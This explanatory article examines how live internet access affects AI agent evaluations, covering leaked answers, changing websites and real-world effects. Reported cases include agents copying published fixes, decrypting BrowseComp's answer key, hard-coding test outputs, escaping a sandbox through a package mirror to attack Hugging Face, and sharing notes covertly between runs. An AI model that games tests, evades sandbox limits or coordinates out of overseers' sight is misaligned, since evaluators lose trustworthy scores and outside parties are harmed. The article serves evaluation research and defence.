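# Live internet access in AI agent evaluations: leaked answers, real-world effects and changing websites

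## What internet access means in an agent test, and why evaluators grant it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal. Companies, governments and academic researchers test agents to learn whether they can repair software, find obscure facts or break into a computer network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes these tests as checks on whether a model can use tools to solve complex problems over many turns of feedback. Some evaluators run the agent on a machine with no internet access, while others connect it to the open internet, usually for good reasons. The connection can distort the score, make it hard to compare with other scores, and allow the agent's actions to affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

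### How an agent test works

A test gives the agent a task, which consists of instructions and a condition for success. Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a public software library, which is code that other programmers download and build on. To make such a task, evaluators choose a bug that the library's maintainers fixed long ago and restore the code to the version just before the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives the old code and a written description of the bug, often the original report from the code-hosting site GitHub. Sometimes the agent also receives an input that triggers the bug, or instructions for building the program.

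The model acts by writing text, which can include requests to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder or running a program. Software around the model carries out each request and returns the result, which the model reads before making the next one. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how this works in Inspect, AISI's testing framework, where the controlling program sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI treats isolation as three separate matters: which tools the model has, how well the host machine resists a break-out, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A model can have internet access through the sandbox's network or through a tool that connects to the web separately.

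A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. Evaluators usually do several runs, because the same agent may succeed on one and fail on another. Each run produces a transcript, which records the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. For the library bug, the grader is typically a program that executes the library's own tests. It checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still pass.

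*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Checking the outcome catches false claims of success, but not real successes achieved by improper means. If one agent works out a repair and another copies the maintainers' repair from the web, the two patches may be identical, and a grader that only runs the tests will pass both.

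### Levels of access

An evaluator can give an agent full internet access, none, or many levels in between, by controlling which network traffic can leave the sandbox. Engineers call this outgoing traffic egress.

| Level of access | What the agent can read | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files that the evaluators put in the sandbox | Files in the sandbox |
| Package mirror only | Published software, often including its source code | Nothing outside, if the mirror refuses uploads |
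| Search tool that returns text | Titles and passages that match a query | Almost nothing outside |
| Fetch tool for pages | The contents of any public page whose address the agent has | Very little, since asking for a page normally alters nothing |
| Full browser | Pages that require clicking, scrolling or logging in | Whatever a visitor can change: forms, messages, orders, account settings |
| Command line with open egress | Anything online that a program can download | Whatever a person with a computer and the same passwords could change, including other people's machines |

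A package mirror is a local copy of, or gateway to, a public software library, from which a sandbox can install programs. This connection looks like the most harmless one, but it may be enough to give away the answer to the bug-repair task, because the newest version of the library contains the fix and an agent that can install it can read it. A mirror is also not always read-only. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) warns that permission to reach a service gives access to the whole service, so an agent may be able to leave data on a mirror for a later run to collect.

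A search tool can use a frozen corpus, an unchanging set of pages that stands in for the live web. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents forecast world events as simulated days pass. They search a stored collection of news articles, and the search tool returns only articles dated no later than the simulated day. The sandbox has no direct internet access except the connection to the model.

A fetch tool is meant only to read websites, while a browser can also change things on them. Web software marks every request with a method. GET asks for a copy of something, while POST, PUT and DELETE ordinarily submit, replace or remove something. An early task format from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this distinction. Each task had to declare whether the agent got no internet, GET requests only, or full internet, according to *Bounty*, METR's call for new test tasks. OpenAI's coding agent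 Codex has a similar setting, which allows GET and two other methods for reading and blocks the rest, according to its documentation, *Agent internet access*. The distinction is a convention, though, and websites can break it. For example, a link can cancel a subscription as soon as anyone opens it. An agent can also use a GET request to send data out by writing the data into the address it requests.

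Evaluators can also be wrong about which level they have granted. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, describes two ways this can happen. If evaluators supply no configuration file for the sandbox, Inspect generates one that turns off network access. If they write their own, perhaps only to cap memory, it replaces the generated file entirely, and the underlying container software allows outbound traffic by default. Turning off network access also affects only what runs inside the sandbox, so a web search tool that runs outside it still works.

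The reverse mistake is to remove the search and fetch tools but leave the command line connected to the internet. Le and colleagues point out that an agent can then download a page with a one-line command. They surveyed five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) used to test bug-repairing agents, and none blocked internet access at the network level. Two left the decision about access entirely to whoever ran the test. An agent's internet access therefore depends on the most permissive route open to it, whatever its list of tools suggests.

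This affects anyone who reads published scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a widely used benchmark of real bugs from Python libraries. In late 2025, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* disclosed that the centre had been running it with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, and discovered the difference by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

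### Why evaluators grant access

The simplest reason to grant internet access is that the task is to use the web. BrowseComp, a benchmark that Anthropic cites, asks agents for facts that are hard to find on the open web and easy to check once found. Without web access, an agent could only answer from memory, and the benchmark would no longer measure its ability to search. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability under test. But testing web use doesn't always require live internet access. WebArena, a test of browser skills such as placing an order in a shop, uses websites that the evaluators host themselves, so the agent can use a full browser without sending orders to real shops.

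Evaluators also grant internet access so that the agent can install software. Before it can run the library's tests, it may have to install several other packages that the library depends on. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet that CAISI saw in its evaluations. Le and colleagues observe that if the sandbox prevents this, the agent may do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Evaluators can install everything in advance, which is often sensible for a narrow task, but AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need for a long one.

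The third reason is realism, which matters most in security testing. A criminal using an agent would have internet access, so a test of how dangerous the agent could be in criminal hands should include it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute enabled open access in a 2026 test of hacking ability so that the conditions would reflect what a capable human attacker could do, including downloading tools. In capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where the goal is to find a hidden string called the flag, CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and look up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorised integers, as a human competitor would.

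Internet access also makes tests of harmless use more realistic. A programmer who receives a bug report containing a link will open it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports bug-repair tests in which agents could not fetch web pages, and acknowledges that some tasks may therefore have lacked part of the bug description. The researchers accepted this because they judged leaked answers to be the greater risk.

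### Three costs of different kinds

The first problem is answer leakage, in which the agent obtains the answer, or material that reveals it, instead of working it out as intended. In the running example, the agent finds the maintainers' fix online and copies it. In tests where CAISI had left the internet on so that agents could install packages, it found that OpenAI's o3 had used the connection to read newer versions of the libraries, in which the bugs were already fixed. This happened in two of 498 tasks, too few to change the score much. Leakage through web retrieval during the run is called search-time contamination. It differs from the older problem of test data in a model's training set, and it can affect even a brand-new benchmark, because the agent can look up material that appeared after its training ended.

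Drift, the second drawback, occurs when live websites or search results change between runs in ways that alter a task's difficulty or correct answer. For example, the bug report might link to a discussion that explains the fault. If the link goes dead between March and September, an agent tested in September can't read the explanation that was available to one tested in March.

The third drawback is the real-world effect, a change that a run causes outside the test. An agent that gets stuck on the bug might post a question on the library's public page or submit a half-working repair, and a volunteer maintainer would then spend an evening replying to an agent that is only being tested. Far worse is possible. During security tests in 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations.

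Leaked answers, real-world effects and changing websites do different kinds of damage, so they should not all be treated as noise that comes with realistic testing. Leaked answers bias the score. Suppose two agents can each repair 60 of 100 bugs unaided, but one also looks up the fixes for ten more. The scores are 70 and 60, and repeating the test will not remove the difference. Le and colleagues similarly argue that such flaws are systematic, because some agents are more likely than others to exploit a leak. CAISI's *Background* adds that a test with loopholes penalises models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions.

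Drift in the live web can make a task impossible or, if somebody posts a helpful explanation, easier. Dong and colleagues audited 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, a set of open-web questions, and concluded that five of the tasks were broken, for reasons including defunct search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human. Because they looked only at failures, their audit could not have caught a task that had become easier. Each score may still be a fair record of what the agent managed on the web that day, but drift makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If one agent scores 60 in March and another scores 55 in September, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the agents. Testing both in the same week would remove most of this difficulty, but it would not prevent agents from finding leaked answers.

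Real-world effects may leave the score valid. An agent that pesters a maintainer may still go on to repair the bug honestly. The harm falls on people who never agreed to take part in the test. Evaluators can discard a run if they find a copied answer in the transcript, and they can repeat a run that met a dead link. They cannot unsend a message, so they need to protect against real-world effects before the run starts. They can limit what the agent can change, restrict which sites it can reach, or set up a monitor that can stop it midway. These limits do not necessarily prevent the problems caused by leaked answers and changing websites. For example, an agent restricted to reading pages can do little to a stranger, but it can still read a published fix for the bug.

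## How test answers reach an agent through the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, formally defined search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (August 2025). It occurs when a search retrieves material that contains clues to a question's answer because the material derives from the test itself. The clearest example is a copy of the test's answers that someone else has posted on a public website.

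Taken literally, this definition leaves out the library bug. The maintainers' fix does not derive from the test, because the evaluators built the test around the fix. CAISI uses a broader concept, solution contamination, which covers any information beyond what the evaluators intended and beyond what the agent would have in the real situation that the test imitates. For example, a programmer facing a new bug cannot look up a fix that nobody has written yet. The broader concept is more useful for judging a score, because a copied answer raises the score in the same way whichever page it came from.

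### Why a new test can still leak

Using a test written after a model's training ended offers some protection against contamination of the training data. A model whose training ended in January cannot have memorised a test written in March. But if someone uploads that test with its answers in April, an agent can find them online in May.

A model's memory of a test doesn't change after training ends, but copies and discussions of the test accumulate online, so the same model may copy more answers in a later run.

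Turning off retrieval is one way to separate the two. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave BrowseComp's questions to models without web access or files to read. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, although they are supposed to require long searches. A group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute the high figure to the breadth of knowledge stored in the model. An agent with that much knowledge may guess a candidate and use the web only to confirm it, so a run may test little searching even if no leaked page appears in its transcript.

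### Where the answers are

The most direct sources are sites that host datasets, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where researchers share test sets. Some tests are gated, meaning that users must request access before they can download the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred fields, is gated on Hugging Face, and so is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But anyone with access can upload an open copy, and Han and colleagues found several. In one of their runs, an agent had already calculated a wrong answer when it found an open copy of HLE, and it gave the dataset's answer instead. Coding tests leak in the same way. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the coding-software company Cursor, Jain describes an agent that found a mirror of the SWE-bench dataset, with the hidden tests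 and the correct repair on the same page.

Agents can also find answers from past competitions online. After a capture-the-flag contest, competitors often publish walkthroughs of how they solved each challenge. Cybench takes its 40 challenges from real contests, so walkthroughs exist for many of them. In a transcript that CAISI published, GPT-5 downloaded one of these walkthroughs from the command line, searched it for "HTB", which matched the flag format, and submitted what it found. Answers to school and professional examinations are online too. Many medical tests reuse real examination questions, which revision sites, question banks and forums had already copied. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent taking the answer to a medical question from Chegg, a homework-help site.

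In bug-repair tests, an agent can read the fix in a newer version of the library, as o3 did, or open the pull request, which is the proposed change that the maintainers accepted. In a run that Jain reproduces, the agent asked GitHub's programming interface which files the accepted change had modified, and the response also included the edits.

Papers and posts that quote test items are harder to trace. Authors print sample questions to show what a test is like, and people on forums argue about the answers. Wang and colleagues think this explains part of the leakage they found on recent tests. Transcripts of earlier runs are another source. Pang and colleagues found agents reading the published solution attempts of previous agents. Han and colleagues warn that open search logs can spread test items in this way, but they released their own complete logs so that others could audit the results.

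An agent can find a test answer online without looking for one, because a search for the wording of a question may return both the question and its answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also lists cases from 2026 in which agents deliberately searched for an answer key. Cutting the connection does not remove answers that are already in the sandbox. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open, and code repositories often come with a history that includes the fix the agent is asked to write.

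### How often search agents found a copied test

Han and colleagues measured the dataset-host route on three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its interface let them block particular sites and filter pages by date, and they ran the agents in May and June 2025. The agents took HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of 4,326 short factual questions), none of which was designed to measure web search. They ran GPQA four times to reduce chance variation.

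The researchers logged the address of every page the agent retrieved for each question. They counted a question as contaminated if any address contained both "huggingface" and a form of the test's name, such as "gpqa" or "hle". On HLE, about 3.4% of questions were contaminated for each of the three agents. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, so the study's headline figure of about 3% describes HLE better than the other two tests.

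The check misses copies on other sites and copies on Hugging Face under another name. It can also overcount, because a page with a matching address may not have displayed the answer, and the letters "hle" occur in words like "athlete". Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Those agents may still have found answers elsewhere.

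On HLE, the Sonar agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

The 15% figure probably means percentage points, not 15% of the original accuracy. Han and colleagues never call it relative, and elsewhere they use a per cent sign for the difference between two accuracies, as when they write that OpenAI's o3 leads its o4-mini by 2.2% on HLE. More importantly, the fall applies only to the contaminated questions, of which there were 80 to 86 on HLE for each agent. CAISI later summarised the result as a fall of about 15% in the models' performance without mentioning this restriction, so a reader could easily take it for a fall in the whole score. The abstract of the workshop version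 of *Search-Time Data Contamination* instead gives "up to 20% difference on HLE".

Across all of HLE and SimpleQA, blocking Hugging Face lowered scores modestly, and far less than turning search off did. Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE roughly tripled when it could search, so most of its gain came from sites other than Hugging Face. Some of that gain may also have been leakage, since scores on both tests also fell when Han and colleagues allowed only pages from before each test's release. However, their date filter relied on incomplete page data, and pages written after the release may contain useful knowledge unrelated to the test.

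### What a leak adds to a score

The effect on a whole score depends on how many answers leak and on how much each leak helps. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the answer leaks. Let *A* be the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leak open, and *B* its accuracy on the same questions with the leak closed. If closing the leak changes nothing on the other questions, then

inflation = *p* × (*A* − *B*)

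With Han and colleagues' figures, the inflation is 3% × 15 points = 0.45 points. Sonar Pro found copies of 84 of HLE's 2,500 questions, and 15% of 84 is about 13 questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. If the 15% were a relative drop, an agent that scored 40% on the leaked questions would score 34% without the copies, and the inflation would be only 3% × 6 points = 0.18 points.

The formula implies that inflation can never exceed the leaked share, because each leaked question can add at most one correct answer. A leak also adds little to the score when the agent would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

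Pang and colleagues' BrowseComp figures can be used to check the formula. They first ran five open agents without blocking leaks, and flagged a run if the agent visited pages associated with the test and a judge model classified the content as closely matching the question. They then blocked the leaks by filtering web pages and restricting access to files. In the table below, predicted inflation is the leaked share times the difference between the two accuracies.

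| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, leak open | Accuracy on those runs, leak closed | Predicted inflation | Measured fall in whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
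| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The predictions come within 0.2 points of the measured drops. DeepSeek-V4-Flash encountered fewer leaks than Apodex-mini but gained more from them in total, because Apodex-mini could answer most of its leaked questions without help. Readers can therefore infer little from a leak rate alone about how much to lower a score.

### Three grades of leakage

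Han and colleagues treated every matching address alike, but in June 2026 Wang and colleagues separated three grades of exposure. The mildest is benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include addresses that point to a test, whether or not the agent opens them. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage its writer drew on, without the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question and the answer together.

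Each grade of leak had its own detection method. For metadata, a program compared web addresses with a list of dataset hosts, examination sites and test names. For question context, it found the longest run of text that the page shared with the question and divided its length by the length of the question. A language model then read the retrieved content and judged whether it gave away the answer. On Medbullets, one of the smaller tests, the model caught 83.3% of the explicit leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, a larger test, about 95% of its alarms were correct.

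Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent that searches the web over many steps, because the researchers could inspect its full transcripts. They ran it on six sets of medical and biological questions. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, it retrieved explicit answers for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The rate was about 8% on the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and between 1% and 3% on the other four sets.

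Only the explicit leaks helped consistently. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answer before and after each event, counting a missing answer as wrong. On MedMCQA, the provisional answer was right 19% of the time before an explicit leak and 79% afterwards. When the agent saw only an address associated with a test, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%. Retrieving the question without its answer had mixed effects, but on most of the tests it made an explicit leak more likely in a later step. A leaked answer sometimes misled the agent at first because the website listed the options in a different order.

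The study's headline finding is that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, a figure it gives for a set of 149 HLE questions. The figure appears to be the 4.05-point gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its accuracy on the 77 for which no test-related address turned up (20.78%). But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. It got all three right, and if it had got them all wrong without the leak, its score would have been 2.0 points lower. Explicit leaks can therefore account for at most half of the gap. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives minus 2.9 points, which would imply that leakage made the agent less accurate.

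The subtraction compares different questions, and Wang and colleagues assume that the groups are equally difficult. This is doubtful, because an agent may search longer on a hard question and so have more chances to come across a leak. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, raise this objection to natural comparisons in general. They add that blocking a site, as Han and colleagues did, can also change the rest of the search, and that an extra source can alter an agent's behaviour even when the source gives a wrong answer.

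Their own experiment avoids these problems by planting the leak. They took 135 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and gave each to three models under matched conditions. The models had either the normal material, the normal material plus a source that stated the correct answer, or the same source with a plausible wrong answer instead. Accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. On a smaller set of questions, they split the answer between two sources, neither sufficient alone, and the difference was still 11.8 points for one model and 14.6 for another. This is good evidence that agents use leaked answers when they find them, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens. Part of the difference may also come from the wrong answer lowering accuracy.

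Commercial agents can encounter leaked answers very often and still gain little from web search. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing examinations. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, but scored only two points higher with web search (99%) than without it (97%). Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions but a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

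### Newer coding agents copy more

CAISI's counts come from transcripts it had collected for other purposes up to late 2025. A language model searched the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful copying. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three solutions that GPT-5 had taken from the web and one that o3 had. None of the other models it checked, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, had solved a task this way. CAISI did not run every model the same number of times, so these counts are not rates. The two fixes that o3 copied on SWE-bench Verified could have raised its score by at most 0.4 points. CAISI cautions that its search tool may have missed cases.

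Both o3 and GPT-5 are older models, from 2025. In June 2026, Jain reported an audit of 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug-repair tasks. An auditing model read each transcript without being shown whether the repair had passed. It judged that in 57% of the runs the agent had found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and that in another 9% the agent had found the fix in the repository's history. The tests, prompts and auditors all differ from CAISI's, so the 57% and 0.4% figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

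Jain then removed the repository history and blocked all internet access except to software registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The fall for Opus is large, but much smaller than the share of its runs that succeeded with a copied repair. According to the audit, 63% of its successful repairs were copies, which is about 55% of all runs. If the whole fall of 14.1 points came from those runs, Opus could have produced about three quarters of the copied repairs by itself.

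Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia (2026) found the same pattern in three open models in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They used SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 bug-repair tasks in nine programming languages. They removed later fixes from the repository histories and had three judge models vote on each transcript. With network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed 89.6% of its runs, and in 72.1% of all runs it passed with the help of a fix it had retrieved or remembered. Without network access, its pass rate fell by 12.7 points to 76.9%. The other two models' pass rates fell by 12.6 and 9.4 points.

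Cutting the network also prevents honest uses, such as reading documentation, so part of those falls might have had nothing to do with leaks. Another condition suggests that this part was small. Ludwig and colleagues left the network on but told the agents to work out the repair independently, without looking up the original. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next again scored 76.9%, and the other two models came within about two points of their scores without the network. Memorized fixes were harder to rule out. With the network off and no such instruction, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still passed 26.3% of its runs with the aid of a shortcut, presumably in most cases by reproducing a fix from its training data.

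With network access, the same three models attempted shortcuts in more than half of their runs on DeepSWE, which uses original tasks, but a shortcut helped them pass in only 3% to 8% of runs. Turning off the network lowered their scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

Copying does not appear to rise with every new model. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under Jain's restrictions and Opus 4.8 lost 14.1, but the gaps for OpenAI's models were generally smaller and did not grow in the same way. In an overview, Rogero also calls the wider evidence on gaming tests mixed. The effort evaluators allow the model affects how much copying inflates its score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, moving Opus 4.8 from the "high" to the "max" setting appeared to add 8.1 points. Under the restrictions it added 2.8, so most of the apparent benefit of thinking for longer came from fixes the agent had looked up.

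Measurements can disagree even for one model on one test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing later code from the repository history of SWE-bench Pro, with no change to web access, lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.87 points. Jain blocked both the later history and the web, and found a drop of less than one point. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping made it copy more. The 6.87-point drop is also larger than the recorded copying can explain. In the transcripts, Opus 4.6 opened the exact fix in 4.67% of tasks, which could add at most 4.67 points. Either the agent also read the fix in ways that this count missed, such as by listing the whole history with its edits, or part of the drop was chance variation between runs.

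### When a small average matters

An inflation of 0.45 points makes little difference in many comparisons, but it matters when scores are close. Han and colleagues point out that a one-point change can reorder the top of HLE's ranking. Leaks can change the order because agents differ in how often they copy and how much they gain from it. In Pang and colleagues' tests, Agents-A1 scored 63.4% on BrowseComp with leaked answers accessible and 58.3% with them blocked. Their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6%, which puts it behind Agents-A1 in the first case and ahead in the second. They have an interest in that result, though the formula gives the same fall for Agents-A1. Cursor's data show a reversal against the company's own model, Composer 2.5, which led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.8 points in the ordinary test but trailed it by 4.5 in the restricted one.

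Leaks can also hide a real difference between agents. A weaker agent gains more from leaked answers because it would have missed more of those questions without them. In Luo and Peng's experiment, the larger of two models from the same family led by 5.0 points without planted answers. With the correct answers planted, the smaller model led by 0.6 points, effectively a tie.

Leaked answers distort scores more on hard tests than on easy ones. An agent that can solve 90 of 100 questions gains little from 3 leaked answers, because it could probably have solved most of those questions anyway. An agent that can solve only 2 may score 5 with the same leak, and a reader would conclude that the ability being tested had more than doubled.

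Leaked answers matter most when a test result triggers a decision about safety. Suppose a developer has committed to stronger safeguards once a model solves half of Cybench's 40 tasks. A model that solves 18 by itself and copies the flags for three more scores 21, which triggers the safeguards. This error is on the cautious side, although it may impose restrictions for no reason. Leaked answers can also cause the opposite error by hiding progress between models. If a newer model, tested without internet access, solves 21 tasks by itself, its score equals the older model's. The developer would see no progress, even though the number of tasks solved unaided rose from 18 to 21.

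## Agents that search for the answer key or the grading code

An agent can come across a leaked answer while researching a question, or it can look for the test itself, for example by typing the benchmark's name into a search engine. Hiding the leaked page usually prevents accidental finds, but an agent that is looking for an answer key may search for another copy. In the best-documented cases, agents started looking for the key or the grading code after failing to solve the task honestly, so this kind of leakage probably affects the hardest tasks most.

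Published leak rates often combine agents that come across test material with agents that search for it. Pang and colleagues, for instance, flagged both search queries and page requests that pointed to test material, so their rates could include an agent that followed an ordinary search result to a dataset as well as one that searched for "browsecomp". Researchers have to read the transcripts to separate the two cases.

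### How an agent recognised BrowseComp

In early 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, both as a single agent and as a multi-agent system. In the multi-agent system, a lead agent with no tools of its own divided the work among subagents that could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in March an improved detection program found 11 questions that the multi-agent system had solved in unintended ways, and three that the single agent had. Nine of the 11 involved ordinary leaks. In the other two, the model guessed that it was taking a test, identified the test and recovered the protected answers.

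*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes two cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers. In one case it began with an honest search that took about 30 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and covered dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it examined the question itself, which was so oddly specific that it might have come from an exam or a benchmark. It also considered whether the question had no answer and was a test of whether an AI would admit defeat. It then worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and reached BrowseComp. OpenAI, which made BrowseComp, had encrypted the answers, but the key was in public code, and the model recovered all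 1,266. In one of the two cases the model confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the answer directly.

One run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median of roughly one million, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). Shorter runs would give the agent less time to search for the answer key or grading code, but they would also prevent it from finding some answers legitimately. Anthropic found that raising the single agent's limit from one million to ten million tokens made a substantial difference on very hard questions. The agent is also most likely to run out of legitimate approaches in the runs that most need the extra time.

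The model tried the same strategy on 16 more questions, but obstacles such as login requirements stopped it. The Decoder adds that in four cases the model completely abandoned the original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Looking for the answer key can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

The leaked answers barely changed the scores. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic marked the single agent's three questions wrong without rerunning them, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The leaks may have inflated that score by less than this, since the agent might have answered some of the three correctly without them.

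The single agent solved 0.24% of questions in unintended ways, and the multi-agent system solved 0.87% that way. These rates include ordinary leaks, although news reports presented them as rates of recovering the answer key. The model tried to recover the key on 18 questions (1.4%) and succeeded on two (0.16%). The multi-agent rate may be higher because several agents working in parallel read more pages and so have more chances to encounter a leak. But the counts are small, at 11 questions and 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if both configurations were equally prone to unintended solutions.

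Anthropic called this the first documented case of a model working out which evaluation it was in without being told. Models more commonly recognise that a task is a test. AISI reports that in one experiment, an agent inferred from its setup and its knowledge of the institute's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Leaving a benchmark's name out of the instructions therefore offers limited protection, especially when the style of the questions makes the benchmark recognisable.

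### Searches that leave hints for later runs

Anthropic's account of the BrowseComp runs also describes a leak that agents create themselves. Some shopping websites turn each search query into a permanent page with the query in its address, even if no product matches, and search engines can then list that page. An agent that searches such a site leaves a record of its current guess. A later agent with the same question may find that record, because the same question tends to prompt similar searches.

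Suppose a question describes an unnamed novelist through three obscure facts. One agent thinks of a candidate and searches a bookshop's website for the name together with one of the facts. Months later, a second agent searches for that fact and finds the resulting page, whose address contains both the fact and the candidate's name. The page offers no evidence that the name is right, so it could mislead the second agent as easily as help it. Few shoppers would type such a query, so the second agent could also infer that other agents have worked on the same question, even if the name is wrong. An agent in Anthropic's tests drew this conclusion and recognised that the pages had nothing to do with the answer.

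These hints mean that repeated runs can't be assumed to be independent, because each run on the live web may slightly change what the next one finds. An agent tested in September may find hints left by agents tested in March, which had fewer or none to find. Limiting agents to reading does not prevent this, since requesting a page of search results may be enough to make the website create one. It is unclear how much such hints have changed any score.

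In security tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared package mirror as a message board. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that such communication often began when one agent left a note or file for its own later use, and other agents noticed it and realised they could use the same service to collaborate.

### What grading code offers that an answer does not

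In the bug-repair example, an agent that copies the maintainers' fix at least produces a working library, but one that reads the grader's tests may be able to pass without fixing the bug. If the tests call the faulty function with three inputs, the agent can write code that returns the three expected outputs. Houlamy and colleagues warn that an agent that reads the expected values can hard-code them without implementing the feature.

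Grading code is also useful on more tasks than an answer is. One grader often scores a whole benchmark, so a single weakness in it may let an agent pass hundreds of tasks, possibly including some that have no solution.

Both advantages mattered in OpenAI's tests, which used the ExploitGym benchmark. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduces 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must develop it into an attack that runs code without permission. As proof, it submits a flag that it should be able to read only if the attack works. To pass, it also needs the approval of a second AI agent, which reads the transcript and decides whether the first used the intended flaw or took a shortcut, such as an easier flaw or a published attack. The best model tested in the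 paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit.

OpenAI ran its own version of ExploitGym in July 2026 and did not intend the agents to have internet access. The agents got online through flaws in the package mirror, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. Some also read the ExploitGym paper and its public code. According to OpenAI, the code made the flags easy to work out, and most agents already had the correct one. But they had also learned about the judge from the paper and concluded that a flag worked out from the code would not be enough.

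OpenAI's grader had no such judge. It checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases days after they had found the correct flag. The attacks did not raise their scores, so the scores did not reflect the harm. The agents reasoned soundly from wrong information, because the published grader differed from the one in use. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning, in which a model thinks about how a task is graded or overseen, metagaming. In earlier research, it had found that metagaming increased during the training of o3 and newer models.

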